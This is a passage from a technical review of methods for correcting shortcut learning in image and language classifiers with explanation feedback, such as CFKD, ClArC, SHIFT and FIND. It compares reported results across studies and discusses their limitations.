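| Images | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
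| Squares (artificial) | is the small square bright or dark? | brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | is the person smiling? | opacity of a planted watermark |
| CelebA Blond | is the person blond? | gender |
| Camelyon17 | does the tissue contain breast cancer? | colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | is the ovarian follicle growing? | size of the follicle |

Each of the first four datasets has two versions. In the symmetric version, 2% of the images in each class break the shortcut. In the asymmetric version, 2% of the images in one class break it, and half the images in the other class do. Each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images, so a minority group has eight images for training and two for validation. Follicles is too small to resample, but its smallest group has 93 training images.

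For each dataset, they trained one ResNet-18 from random weights and then corrected that same network with each method. Two of the methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, correct a direction inside the network. The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses a different kind of explanation. An image generator alters a photograph slightly until the network's prediction flips, for example from "not smiling" to "smiling". A teacher, in practice a human expert, then judges whether the person is now smiling. If the only change is a bolder watermark, the teacher says no, and the altered image joins the training data with its original label. Such an image is a counterexample whose alteration depends on the network's own behaviour.

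The table gives average group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent. The last row averages the nine datasets.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
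| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
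| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

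By average group accuracy, CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets, and all three explanation-based methods had higher means than the other two methods. By worst-group accuracy, CFKD came first on only four, and Group DRO matched P-ClArC. Delzer and Bender treat average group accuracy as the main measure, partly because they used it to choose the settings of every method except CFKD.

On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, CFKD did not change average accuracy but lowered worst-group accuracy by six points. The researchers suspected the generated images were at fault but could not tell what was wrong with them, because they lacked the expertise to judge altered tissue. A hospital could ask its pathologists, but a failed CFKD run is still harder to diagnose than a failed DFR run.

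The study reports one result per method and dataset, with no margins of error. The researchers also repeated the experiments with group labels from a partly automatic procedure, which incidentally shows how much the scores can vary. On Squares, those labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet RR-ClArC's score on the symmetric version rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, and P-ClArC's score on the asymmetric version fell from 85.2% to 76.2%. Differences of seven to nine points on a single dataset can therefore be due to chance. Chance is a less plausible explanation for CFKD's mean lead of 13 points over Group DRO than for its five-point lead over RR-ClArC.

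### What each method received

| Method | What people would have to supply |
|---|---|
| DFR | group labels for 32 training images (372 for Follicles) |
| Group DRO | group labels for every training image |
| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | labels showing which images of one class contain the shortcut |
| CFKD | a judgement on each generated image, four per original |

All the methods except CFKD also needed group labels for the validation images. DFR's requirement takes more work than it looks, because someone has to find the eight exceptions among the 400 training images of a class before building the balanced set. CFKD needs no group labels, but with 1,000 images, the teacher has to judge about 4,000 altered ones.

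The teacher in the experiments was a second network that Delzer and Bender had trained on a balanced version of the data. They describe it as a stand-in for an expert, and a pathologist can indeed recognise cancer without having seen this dataset. But they did not give DFR the separate balanced data that its inventors recommend, because they considered extra data an unfair advantage. CFKD therefore had indirect access to information that the other methods lacked. Delzer and Bender could have measured how much of CFKD's lead came from this information by retraining the last layer on the teacher's training data.

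The data seem to have mattered more than the training method. DFR barely improved the network on symmetric Squares, and Delzer and Bender offer two explanations. The more plausible one is that the network had already memorised the 32 images in DFR's balanced set, so the loss was close to zero and retraining changed almost nothing. The other is that retraining the last layer may not be enough when the features are simple, but CFKD also retrained only the last layer and reached 94.5% on the same dataset, so the valid feature must already have been available to that layer. The Follicles results also fit the first explanation, since the network initially classified only 81.6% of the 372 images correctly and DFR raised average group accuracy by ten points. Group DRO faced the same obstacle as DFR on Squares, because the researchers applied it to networks that had finished training instead of using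 it from the start.

CFKD also avoided the problem of choosing settings using very small validation groups. When a group has two images, classifying one more correctly raises average group accuracy by 12.5 points. A network that classifies only 30% of a minority group correctly still has about a 9% chance of getting both images right, so a large search has many chances to select a poor network by luck. RR-ClArC had the most settings to search, with λ anywhere from 0.1 to 10 million. CFKD mostly used default settings, and its stopping point depended on how often the teacher agreed that an altered image had changed class.

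CFKD's lead grew when the labels were poorer. These labels came from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a partly automatic procedure that sorts attribution maps into clusters, after which a person decides which clusters reflect the shortcut. It produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. In the worst case, only six of the 30 images it put in a minority group belonged there. Across those five datasets, RR-ClArC's mean fell from 79.1% to 75.8% and DFR's from 69.6% to 65.7%, while CFKD stayed at 85.0%. DFR and Group DRO also depend on explanations when they use these labels, so the ranking does not cleanly separate methods that use explanations from methods that don't.

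Both researchers had a stake in CFKD. Bender helped develop it, and both worked on Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. They published their code, but a group that did not develop any of the methods needs to confirm the ranking.

### Equal labels, different winners

*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) gives every method the same group labels. It compares DFR and group subsampling, which trains on equal numbers from each group, with a method that edits the network's internal features. This method uses a sparse autoencoder to split the network's activity into narrower features, then switches off the 1% that correlate most strongly with the shortcut. It resembles P-ClArC in using labels to locate the shortcut inside the network,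 although nobody corrects an explanation.

The table shows worst-group accuracy with 25 and then 200 labelled images per group. The shortcut is coloured bandages in the skin images and the background in the bird images.

| Images and network | Uncorrected | DFR | Subsampling | Switching off features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, AlexNet | 38.6 | 47.0 → 66.1 | 45.2 → 66.5 | 52.8 → 58.9 |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 33.5 | 20.6 → 73.0 | 27.7 → 58.1 | 74.9 → 74.8 |
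| Birds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 58.4 → 57.0 | 53.1 → 72.1 | 41.2 → 50.3 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 67.9 | 78.4 → 83.4 | 59.0 → 76.2 | 83.3 → 83.6 |

With 25 labels per group, switching off features did best in three of the four cases. On the skin images with ResNet-50, it beat DFR by 54 points. With 200 labels, that lead shrank to under two points, and subsampling was the best method for AlexNet on both datasets. A study that tested only one amount of labelling could therefore have reached a different conclusion depending on the amount it chose. The network also mattered, because switching off features worked very well on ResNet-50 but came last on the bird images with AlexNet at both amounts.

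### When exceptions are easier to find

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) tested no explanation-based method, but their results show how well a very simple correction, rebalancing, can do. Rebalancing repeats images from the minority groups until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. They compared it with several disentanglement methods, which train the network to keep information about the shortcut separate from information about the disease.

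In one task, the network had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the patient's sex matched the label in 95% of the training images. In the test images, that relationship was reversed. The uncorrected network's AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Rebalancing raised it to 0.84, and the two best disentanglement methods reached 0.85, a difference well within the variation between runs. One of the two, MINE, took 52 minutes to train, while rebalancing took two minutes.

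Exceptions made up 5% of a training set drawn from about 100,000 X-rays, so each minority group probably had far more than eight images. That may explain why reweighting did so much better here than in Delzer and Bender's study, although the tasks and measures also differ. The group labels took little work to obtain because the dataset already recorded each patient's sex. A mask would have been little use, since no region of an X-ray shows only the patient's sex.

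Rebalancing did less well on retinal scans with an artificial noise filter as the shortcut. It raised AUC from 0.74 to 0.90, while rebalancing combined with disentanglement reached 0.98. The filter's presence could still be predicted correctly from the rebalanced network's features in 80% of cases, compared with about 55% for the combination and 50% for guessing. A network can therefore become much better at diagnosis while keeping the information that made the shortcut possible.

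### Making the labels cheaper

Explanations can also reduce the work of labelling. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) start with a few images known to contain an artefact and compute the artefact's direction h in the network's activations. They then score every other image x by h · a(x), where a(x) is the image's activations. A person checks the highest-scoring images first and corrects their labels, and the program recomputes the direction. This method found rulers in skin photographs and pacemakers in X-rays that the existing labels had missed.

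An explainer makes the masks by tracing the score back to the pixels, and a threshold turns the result into a yes-or-no marking. These masks are less dependable. They covered only the edge of a black circle imitating the view through a microscope, because the networks responded to that part.

Pahde and colleagues then compared RRR with members of the ClArC family. All of the methods improved accuracy when the artefact appeared in every class. The comparison could not include RRR when the shortcut was the brightness of the whole X-ray. P-ClArC sometimes did damage. On clean images of the digestive tract, its accuracy was 83%, compared with 97% for RRR and RR-ClArC. The RRR experiments used exact masks, so they don't show how well RRR would work with the automatic ones.

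The study doesn't compare ClArC with DFR or Group DRO, and it couldn't have done so in its controlled tests because the researchers planted each artefact in a single class, which left one of the four groups empty. ClArC can still compute a direction from images of the affected class with and without the artefact. This is a practical advantage over group methods, whichever scores higher when both can run. Real data can also lack a group, as in the skin collection where only benign lesions had coloured patches.

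### More than one shortcut

All the group accuracies above concern a single shortcut that the researchers chose in advance. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested what happens when there are two shortcuts. They pasted city cars and country cars onto backgrounds and added a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the added object each matched the type of car in 95% of the training images.

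The table shows how many percentage points a ResNet-50's accuracy fell below its level under training conditions when one or both shortcuts indicated the wrong class.

| Method and labels | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
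| DFR, background labels | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| DFR, object labels | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| DFR, both labels | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

With labels for the background only, Group DRO made the network much less dependent on the background and more than twice as sensitive to the object. We would expect this, because reweighting the backgrounds leaves the object as a cue that is still right 95% of the time. DFR shifted the network in the same direction, but less. The partial corrections still helped in the hardest case, when both cues were wrong.

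Labels for both shortcuts largely solved the problem for Group DRO, but every additional yes-or-no shortcut doubles the number of groups. If Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets had a second, independent shortcut with 2% exceptions, the 800 training images would include on average only about 0.3 that break both. Bender and colleagues list this splitting of the data into small groups among the main weaknesses of DFR. CFKD can in principle correct several shortcuts at once, because it generates several altered versions of each image, each changing a different feature, but the 2026 study did not test this.

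However, its datasets contained other shortcuts. On Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that appeared in only one class. On CelebA Blond, it often grouped them by background colour. Neither feature had group labels, so the study can't show whether networks that stopped using the hospital's colours or the person's gender came to rely on the bar or the background colour instead.

Li and colleagues did not test masks of the relevant object, which might give different results. A mask of the car marks both the background and the cow as irrelevant in one step, even if nobody has noticed that either is a shortcut. Masks that cover only a known shortcut leave any others unmarked, as happened with the dark corners in Friedrich and colleagues' skin photographs.

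## Language models: feedback on words and internal features

Large language models can read ordinary language, so people can give feedback on explanations without marking words or pixels. Developers can put written explanations in the prompt, use explanations as training targets, or have a model revise its answer after a critique. People can also judge the features inside a model, as they do with FIND. The main studies of these methods used different models and tasks.

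### Explanations in the prompt

With in-context learning, a developer puts a few solved examples in the prompt and the model follows their pattern. The model's parameters don't change, so the correction works only while the examples are in the prompt. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding explanations to the examples helps, and whether it matters who wrote the explanations.

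The models were GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and two Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, all released in 2024. Each prompt included six examples that the model had answered incorrectly when given no examples. The explanations all supported the correct answer and came from people (for the two datasets that included human explanations), from the model itself, or from GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini as a separate annotator.

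The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models and five runs. "Step by step" means the prompt had no examples but told the model to reason before answering.

| Task | Examples only | Step by step | Own explanations | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | 79.1 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| Inference (e-SNLI) | 72.4 | 59.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
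| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7 | 75.2 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1 | 80.6 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Causal judgement | 61.9 | 64.8 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| School mathematics | 72.4 | 80.9 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 |

The best source of explanations depended on the task. Compared with examples alone, explanations from o3-mini raised accuracy by 22.7 points on sarcasm and 24.5 on logic but lowered it by 11.6 on inference. The models' own explanations lowered accuracy on four of the six tasks.

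Dhaini and colleagues conclude that explanations from people and from separate models are the most reliable, but for human explanations this holds only in comparison with the models' own explanations. Adding human explanations changed accuracy by −1.8 points on common-sense questions and +0.2 points on inference, less than the variation between runs. Inference accuracy with human explanations was higher, at 74.1% to 76.3%, when the researchers chose the examples in other ways, but the study reports no score for those examples without explanations.

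Something other than the content of the explanations may account for much of the large gains on sarcasm and logic. The prompts with explanations also asked the model to write its own explanation, and simply telling a model to reason step by step helped a great deal on both tasks. The researchers also shuffled the explanations so that each one accompanied the wrong example. With o3-mini's explanations shuffled, accuracy on sarcasm was still about 75.5%, almost the same as with step-by-step reasoning and no examples. Content mattered more in other cases: shuffling GPT-4o-mini's explanations lowered accuracy on logic by 18.1 points, and shuffling the human ones lowered it by 10.6 points on inference but did not lower it on common-sense questions.

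To separate the two effects, the study would have needed prompts with six plain examples and an instruction to reason. Many current models reason before answering without being told to, so they may gain less from explanations than these four did.

Choosing the models' own explanations by either of two automatic measures of apparent faithfulness raised accuracy by only about one point on average, but some individual changes were very large. On school mathematics, for example, choosing by one measure raised Llama-70B's accuracy by 37.1 points and lowered Mistral-7B's by 40.5. The two measures disagreed about roughly half of the explanations, partly because only the top quarter by one measure counted as faithful.

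### Explanations as training targets

Earlier attempts to train language models to write explanations brought little or no gain in accuracy. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, used a simpler target, the words that make a request to a chatbot unsafe. Their classifier, LEG, is a small language model that screens requests before they reach the chatbot. One output labels the whole request safe or unsafe, and the other labels each word. This is multi-task learning, so the word labels are a second prediction task and don't constrain an attribution map.

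The word labels used for training came from GPT-4o-mini, not from people. The researchers asked it why each request was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe, so one of the questions always contained a false assumption. They kept only the words that appeared in both answers, and only when both answers agreed with the dataset's label. In a request for help to hack into an account and steal personal data, they kept "hack" and "steal personal data". This produced word labels for about two-thirds of the requests in two datasets and 86% in a third dataset.

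The researchers then tested how many of these synthetic labels LEG needed. The table gives F1 in percent for the unsafe class, for both outputs. The bottom row shows the average over three runs for a separate classifier of the same size, trained without word labels.

| Requests with word labels | AEGIS2.0: request | AEGIS2.0: words | WildGuardMix: request | WildGuardMix: words | ToxicChat: request | ToxicChat: words |
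|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.9 | 73.9 | 86.2 | 71.8 | 68.2 | 54.4 |
| 40% | 86.8 | 75.2 | 86.5 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 57.4 |
| 60% | 87.0 | 76.5 | 87.0 | 73.1 | 70.9 | 58.8 |
| All available | 86.6 | 76.6 | 86.4 | 73.3 | 70.4 | 59.9 |
| None | 87.4 | – | 87.2 | – | 76.6 | – |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that labelling about 40% of the requests is enough. At that level, LEG's word scores were within 2.5 points of their final values. But 40% of the requests is about three-fifths of the available labels in the first two datasets, so the saving is smaller than it sounds.

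The benefit was also almost entirely in marking words. The classifier without word labels was better at judging requests in all three datasets. On ToxicChat, LEG flagged too many safe requests, and adjusting its threshold raised its score to 75%, still slightly below the simpler classifier's. The word scores themselves measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, which also labelled the test data. When one expert marked the unsafe words in 50 requests from each dataset, agreement with GPT-4o-mini was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.44 and 0.55. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

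Word labels may help more with unfamiliar requests. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, this version of LEG beat the simpler classifier in five of six cases, by 2.8 points on average. LEG's loss had other additions too, which may account for some of the gain. The 40% experiment tested each model only on the dataset it was trained on, so it doesn't show how many labels this advantage requires.

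To test faithfulness, Islam and Surdeanu hid the words that LEG marked most confidently as unsafe. Hiding one word per request lowered F1 on AEGIS2.0 from 86.5% to 66.7%. The drop shows that the words matter to the classifier, but hiding a word like "kill" can make a request harmless, so even a perfect classifier would change some of its answers.

### Written critiques

A critique describes what is wrong with an answer, and the model then has to write a better one. In Constitutional AI, which Islam and Surdeanu discuss as an alternative to classifiers like theirs, people write general principles and the model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. Developers can then train the model on the revised answers, so the correction persists without the prompt. People write far less this way than if they commented on every answer, but they don't check each critique.

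A critique is explanation feedback only if it corrects the reason for an answer, as "you used the adult dosing table for a child" does. "This dose is too high" corrects only the answer. Unlike a mask, a sentence can specify which property of an object matters.

However, the model may not interpret the explanation as intended, as in Hase and Bansal's artificial task. It may also produce better reasoning for this patient but still use the wrong table for the next one. Testing a critique therefore requires new cases where the faulty reason and the right one lead to different answers.

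### Disabling features in a biography classifier

In both FIND and SHIFT, people judge a model's internal features. Researchers have tested both methods on Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies. Each is labeled with a gender and one of 28 professions, and the task is to predict the profession without relying on gender.

For FIND, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with 30 features to distinguish surgeons from nurses, using 3,832 biographies. The crowd workers' votes disabled 11.3 features on average. The researchers measured bias as the difference between women and men in how often the network made each kind of mistake. This difference fell from 25.0 to 16.3 percentage points for surgeons mislabelled as nurses, and from 33.8 to 14.9 points for nurses mislabelled as surgeons. The single annotator's stricter rule, which disabled every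 feature tied to gendered words, lowered F1 only from 0.950 to 0.933.

On another task, detecting abusive language, gender bias rose after the researchers disabled the features that workers had voted to reject. The workers had kept features that responded to phrases combining abuse with a gendered word. The stricter rule disabled 18 of the 30 features and mostly reduced the bias, but it lowered F1 by 4% on the original dataset and 1% on a second one.

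### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

Features that mix a good pattern with a bad one are a problem in language models too, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a list of numbers x, and the autoencoder rewrites that list as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + …

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present in this text. b is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately and penalises the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at a time. If training works well, each feature responds to one pattern that a person can recognise, such as female pronouns.

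*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a very small language model that represents each token (a word or part of a word) with 512 numbers. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features, or 32,768. The autoencoders left 1–15% of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, and a person who inspects only the features can't judge what is in that remainder.

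SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) uses these features to correct a classifier in four steps:

1. The program estimates how much the classifier's performance on the training data would change if each feature were zero, and keeps the most influential ones.
2. A person looks at the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and at the words that it makes more or less likely, then judges whether it is relevant to the task.
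3. The developers set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. They can also retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still at zero.

Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activity to distinguish professors from nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, which rules out DFR and Group DRO. The researchers inspected 67 features and judged 55 of them irrelevant.

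They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives accuracy in percent. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched what gender alone would predict, so 50 is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
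| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Human judgement gave the same overall accuracy as an automatic choice that used gender labels from the balanced data, and did 13 points better on the worst group.

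### Why SHIFT's larger gain doesn't settle the matter

The two papers report different measures, but both can be converted to the accuracy gap between typical groups (male professors and female nurses) and atypical groups (female professors and male nurses). On SHIFT's balanced test set, this gap is 100 less than twice the gender score. For FIND, it is the average of the two differences in error rates, if the mistakes followed the stereotypes.

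| | FIND | SHIFT with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Professions | surgeon or nurse | professor or nurse |
| Model | small convolutional network | linear classifier on Pythia-70M |
| Gender in the training data | an imperfect clue to profession | a perfect clue to profession |
| Who judged the features | ten crowd workers per feature | the researchers |
| Features removed | 11.3 of 30 | 55 of 67 |
| Accuracy gap, before and after | 29.4 → 15.6 | 74.8 → 4.0 |

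SHIFT closed 95% of its gap and FIND closed 47%. All the other rows of the table show differences besides the technique that could explain these results. The choice of judges may matter most, since FIND's crowd workers kept features that a stricter annotator removed, while SHIFT's inventors judged its features themselves.

The experiment with neurons comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the model and task stayed the same. Marks and colleagues tried to apply SHIFT to Pythia's neurons but gave up because almost none of them were interpretable. Removing 55 neurons worked much less well than removing 55 autoencoder features, even when gender labels guided the choice of neurons. FIND would probably struggle on Pythia for the same reason, though that doesn't count against it on the convolutional networks it was designed for.

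Later studies of the biographies make comparison even harder by changing the test. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies a method that uses no explanations and tests it only on biographies of people whose gender is unusual for their profession. A classifier that relies on gender does much worse on these than on balanced data, so a correction can raise the score more.

### Deleting "he" and "she"

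A much simpler technique does about as well as SHIFT on this task. The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then training a linear classifier on the biased data, gave an accuracy of 93.7% overall and 89.2% on the worst group. Ribeiro and colleagues did essentially the same thing with the words "Posting" and "Host" in 2016.

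The match depends on where the classifier reads the language model's activity. The 93.7% came from layer 1. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, deleting the words gave 86.5%, slightly less than SHIFT without retraining. A team without balanced test data might not know which layer to choose.

The post also reports which of SHIFT's 55 features mattered. Ten came from the very start of the network, where the model has looked up each token but not yet combined it with its neighbours. Removing just those ten gave 85.6% overall and 72.3% on the worst group, while removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. SHIFT may therefore have worked here largely by deleting gendered words indirectly. If so, it could fail on the tasks where deleting words fails, which are the tasks that would justify training autoencoders.

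SHIFT has one advantage that these scores don't capture. A person inspecting features may discover that gender is the shortcut, whereas someone deleting gendered words must already know it. The post suggests harder tests, such as removing a preference for flattery from a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. Deleting words wouldn't be an option there, because no list of words defines flattery.

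### Replacing the person who judges the features

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated SHIFT to compare autoencoders. They extended it to Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model, and to Amazon product reviews. In one version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the features. After the researchers refined its instructions on 60 examples they had labelled by hand, its agreement with them reached a kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. It tended to miss features related to a concept. Another version used no judge and removed the features most useful for predicting gender.

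Karvonen and colleagues score a correction by the share of the lost accuracy it restores. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5% and the target was 93.0%, so SHIFT without retraining would score 0.86. Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of removed features until the autoencoders' scores differed significantly.

The score became part of SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin audited the score in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), using artificial data with known features so that a perfect autoencoder could be constructed. With ten features removed, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. With 50 or more removed, better autoencoders tended to score worse. On Gemma-2-2B, the score sometimes fell as an autoencoder received more training. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using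 the score.

The audit covers the automatic version of SHIFT, which removes a fixed number of features whether or not a person would consider them irrelevant, so it doesn't show that SHIFT fails with a human judge. But it means that a high score on this benchmark is poor evidence that an autoencoder will give people useful features to judge. Chanin also cites studies in which simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders, including one where ordinary linear classifiers did better than classifiers built on autoencoder features.

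Work in 2026 has continued both with and without a human judge. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the human judge but looks for a more efficient way to find the influential features. It trains a sparse linear classifier on autoencoder features from a single layer, and a person then picks out the features related to gender. The study compares this technique with SHIFT on the same biography task, so it remains unclear whether either works when the shortcut isn't a set of words.

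*UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts without human involvement. A language model proposes shortcuts as small programs, such as a check for whether a sentence contains a negation. The method then edits the pattern out of the text without changing the correct label, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. This catches a problem that inspecting the data would miss, because two classifiers can learn different shortcuts from the same examples. BERT relied on patterns associated with contradictions, while RoBERTa, a similar network, did not.

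## When people give the feedback

In most experiments, the feedback came from a program that knew where the shortcut was, or from outlines people had drawn for another purpose. Friedrich and colleagues did simulate faulty masks, but cutting a mask in half doesn't reproduce human mistakes such as misreading a chart or deferring to the model. Studies with real participants give a better idea of the mistakes people make, although few tested more than one way of using the feedback.

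### What people want to correct

In 2009, Stumpf and colleagues showed people a naive Bayes classifier's reasons for sorting emails and collected their free-form feedback. They did this in person, with fewer than 100 participants. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's summary, people understood rules and keywords more easily than explanations that pointed to similar training examples. Some could not see why the absence of a word should make the classifier more certain. Most of the feedback drew on common sense and knowledge of English.

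*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) collected comments on a model that used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve Mechanical Turk workers saw a bar chart of the five features that most influenced each prediction. They left 258 comments, of which 142 were specific enough to use.

| What the comment did | Comments |
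|---|---|
| Asked for a larger or smaller weight | 81 |
| Asked to remove a feature, add one or reverse its effect | 28 |
| Ranked or compared features | 12 |
| Pointed out that features should be combined | 10 |
| Questioned how the weights led to the prediction | 6 |
| Remarked on changes in the explanations | 5 |

A mask can't express the most common kind of request, such as that marital status should count "somewhat less". People rarely said how much less, and the median comment about weights dealt with a single feature. One participant objected that the model had predicted a low income although all the information pointed to a high one. The model had started from the fact that most people earn less than $80,000, which the chart showed as a separate bar. Someone who misreads a chart this way may change a reason that was already sound.

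The comments had no effect on the model, which learned only from the workers' labels. Ghai and colleagues consider updating a complex model from such feedback an open problem. *LIMEADE* (2020) proposes one solution. The user gives advice about the features in an explanation, and the program generates artificial examples with those features to retrain the model.

### Deferring to the model

Ghai and colleagues had two other groups of 12, one that saw the model's predictions without explanations and one that saw neither. When the model was early in training, people agreed with its predictions 55.0% of the time without seeing them, 58.3% when they saw them, and 62.9% when they also saw explanations. Explanations helped people who had done well in the practice round give better labels, but those who had done badly accepted more wrong predictions. With so few people per group and a p-value of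 0.05, this is only tentative evidence.

If the effect is real, it is a particular problem for CAIPI, which asks for feedback on the reasons only when the user accepts the prediction. Ghai and colleagues suspect that people are less likely to find fault with the reasons for a prediction they accept than to see merit in the reasons for one they reject. A simulated user, by contrast, finds every bad reason for a correct prediction.

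### Words against labels

Kulesza and colleagues (2015) gave people equal time with EluciDebug. Those who saw explanations and could adjust words understood the classifier better and corrected it more effectively than those who could only label. But Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) note in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* that the word feedback did not always produce the most accurate classifier. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the extra controls, because the same group had both.

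*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that varied explanations and feedback separately, each with 180 crowd workers. Each worker reviewed 20 emails from the 20 Newsgroups dataset, which a naive Bayes classifier had sorted into hockey and baseball, with or without the three most influential words highlighted. Some workers gave no feedback, some labelled each email, and some named the three words that should matter most. The researchers applied the feedback after the sessions. They raised each named word's weight by 20% for the class the worker chose and lowered it by 20% for the other.

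| Training emails at the start | Accuracy before feedback | After labels | After words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| 200 | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

The gain from words shrank from 9.7 points to 1.4 when the model was already good, partly because there were fewer errors to fix. Words removed 41% of the weak model's errors and 25% of the strong model's. The share removed by labels fell more sharply, from 30% to 13%, because 20 emails more than doubled the weak model's training data but added only a tenth to the strong model's. The lead of words over labels also depends on the 20% adjustment, for which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni could find no justification.

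Showing workers explanations made a difference of less than 0.2 points. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from what people knew about sport rather than from seeing the model's mistakes. The explanations did influence which words workers chose. With the strong model, 52% of the words named by workers who saw explanations were ones the model already relied on, compared with 40% for workers who didn't see them. The test emails came from the same newsgroups as the training emails, so the experiment could not show whether explanations help people find a shortcut, which is the main reason to provide them.

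### Corrections that do not add up

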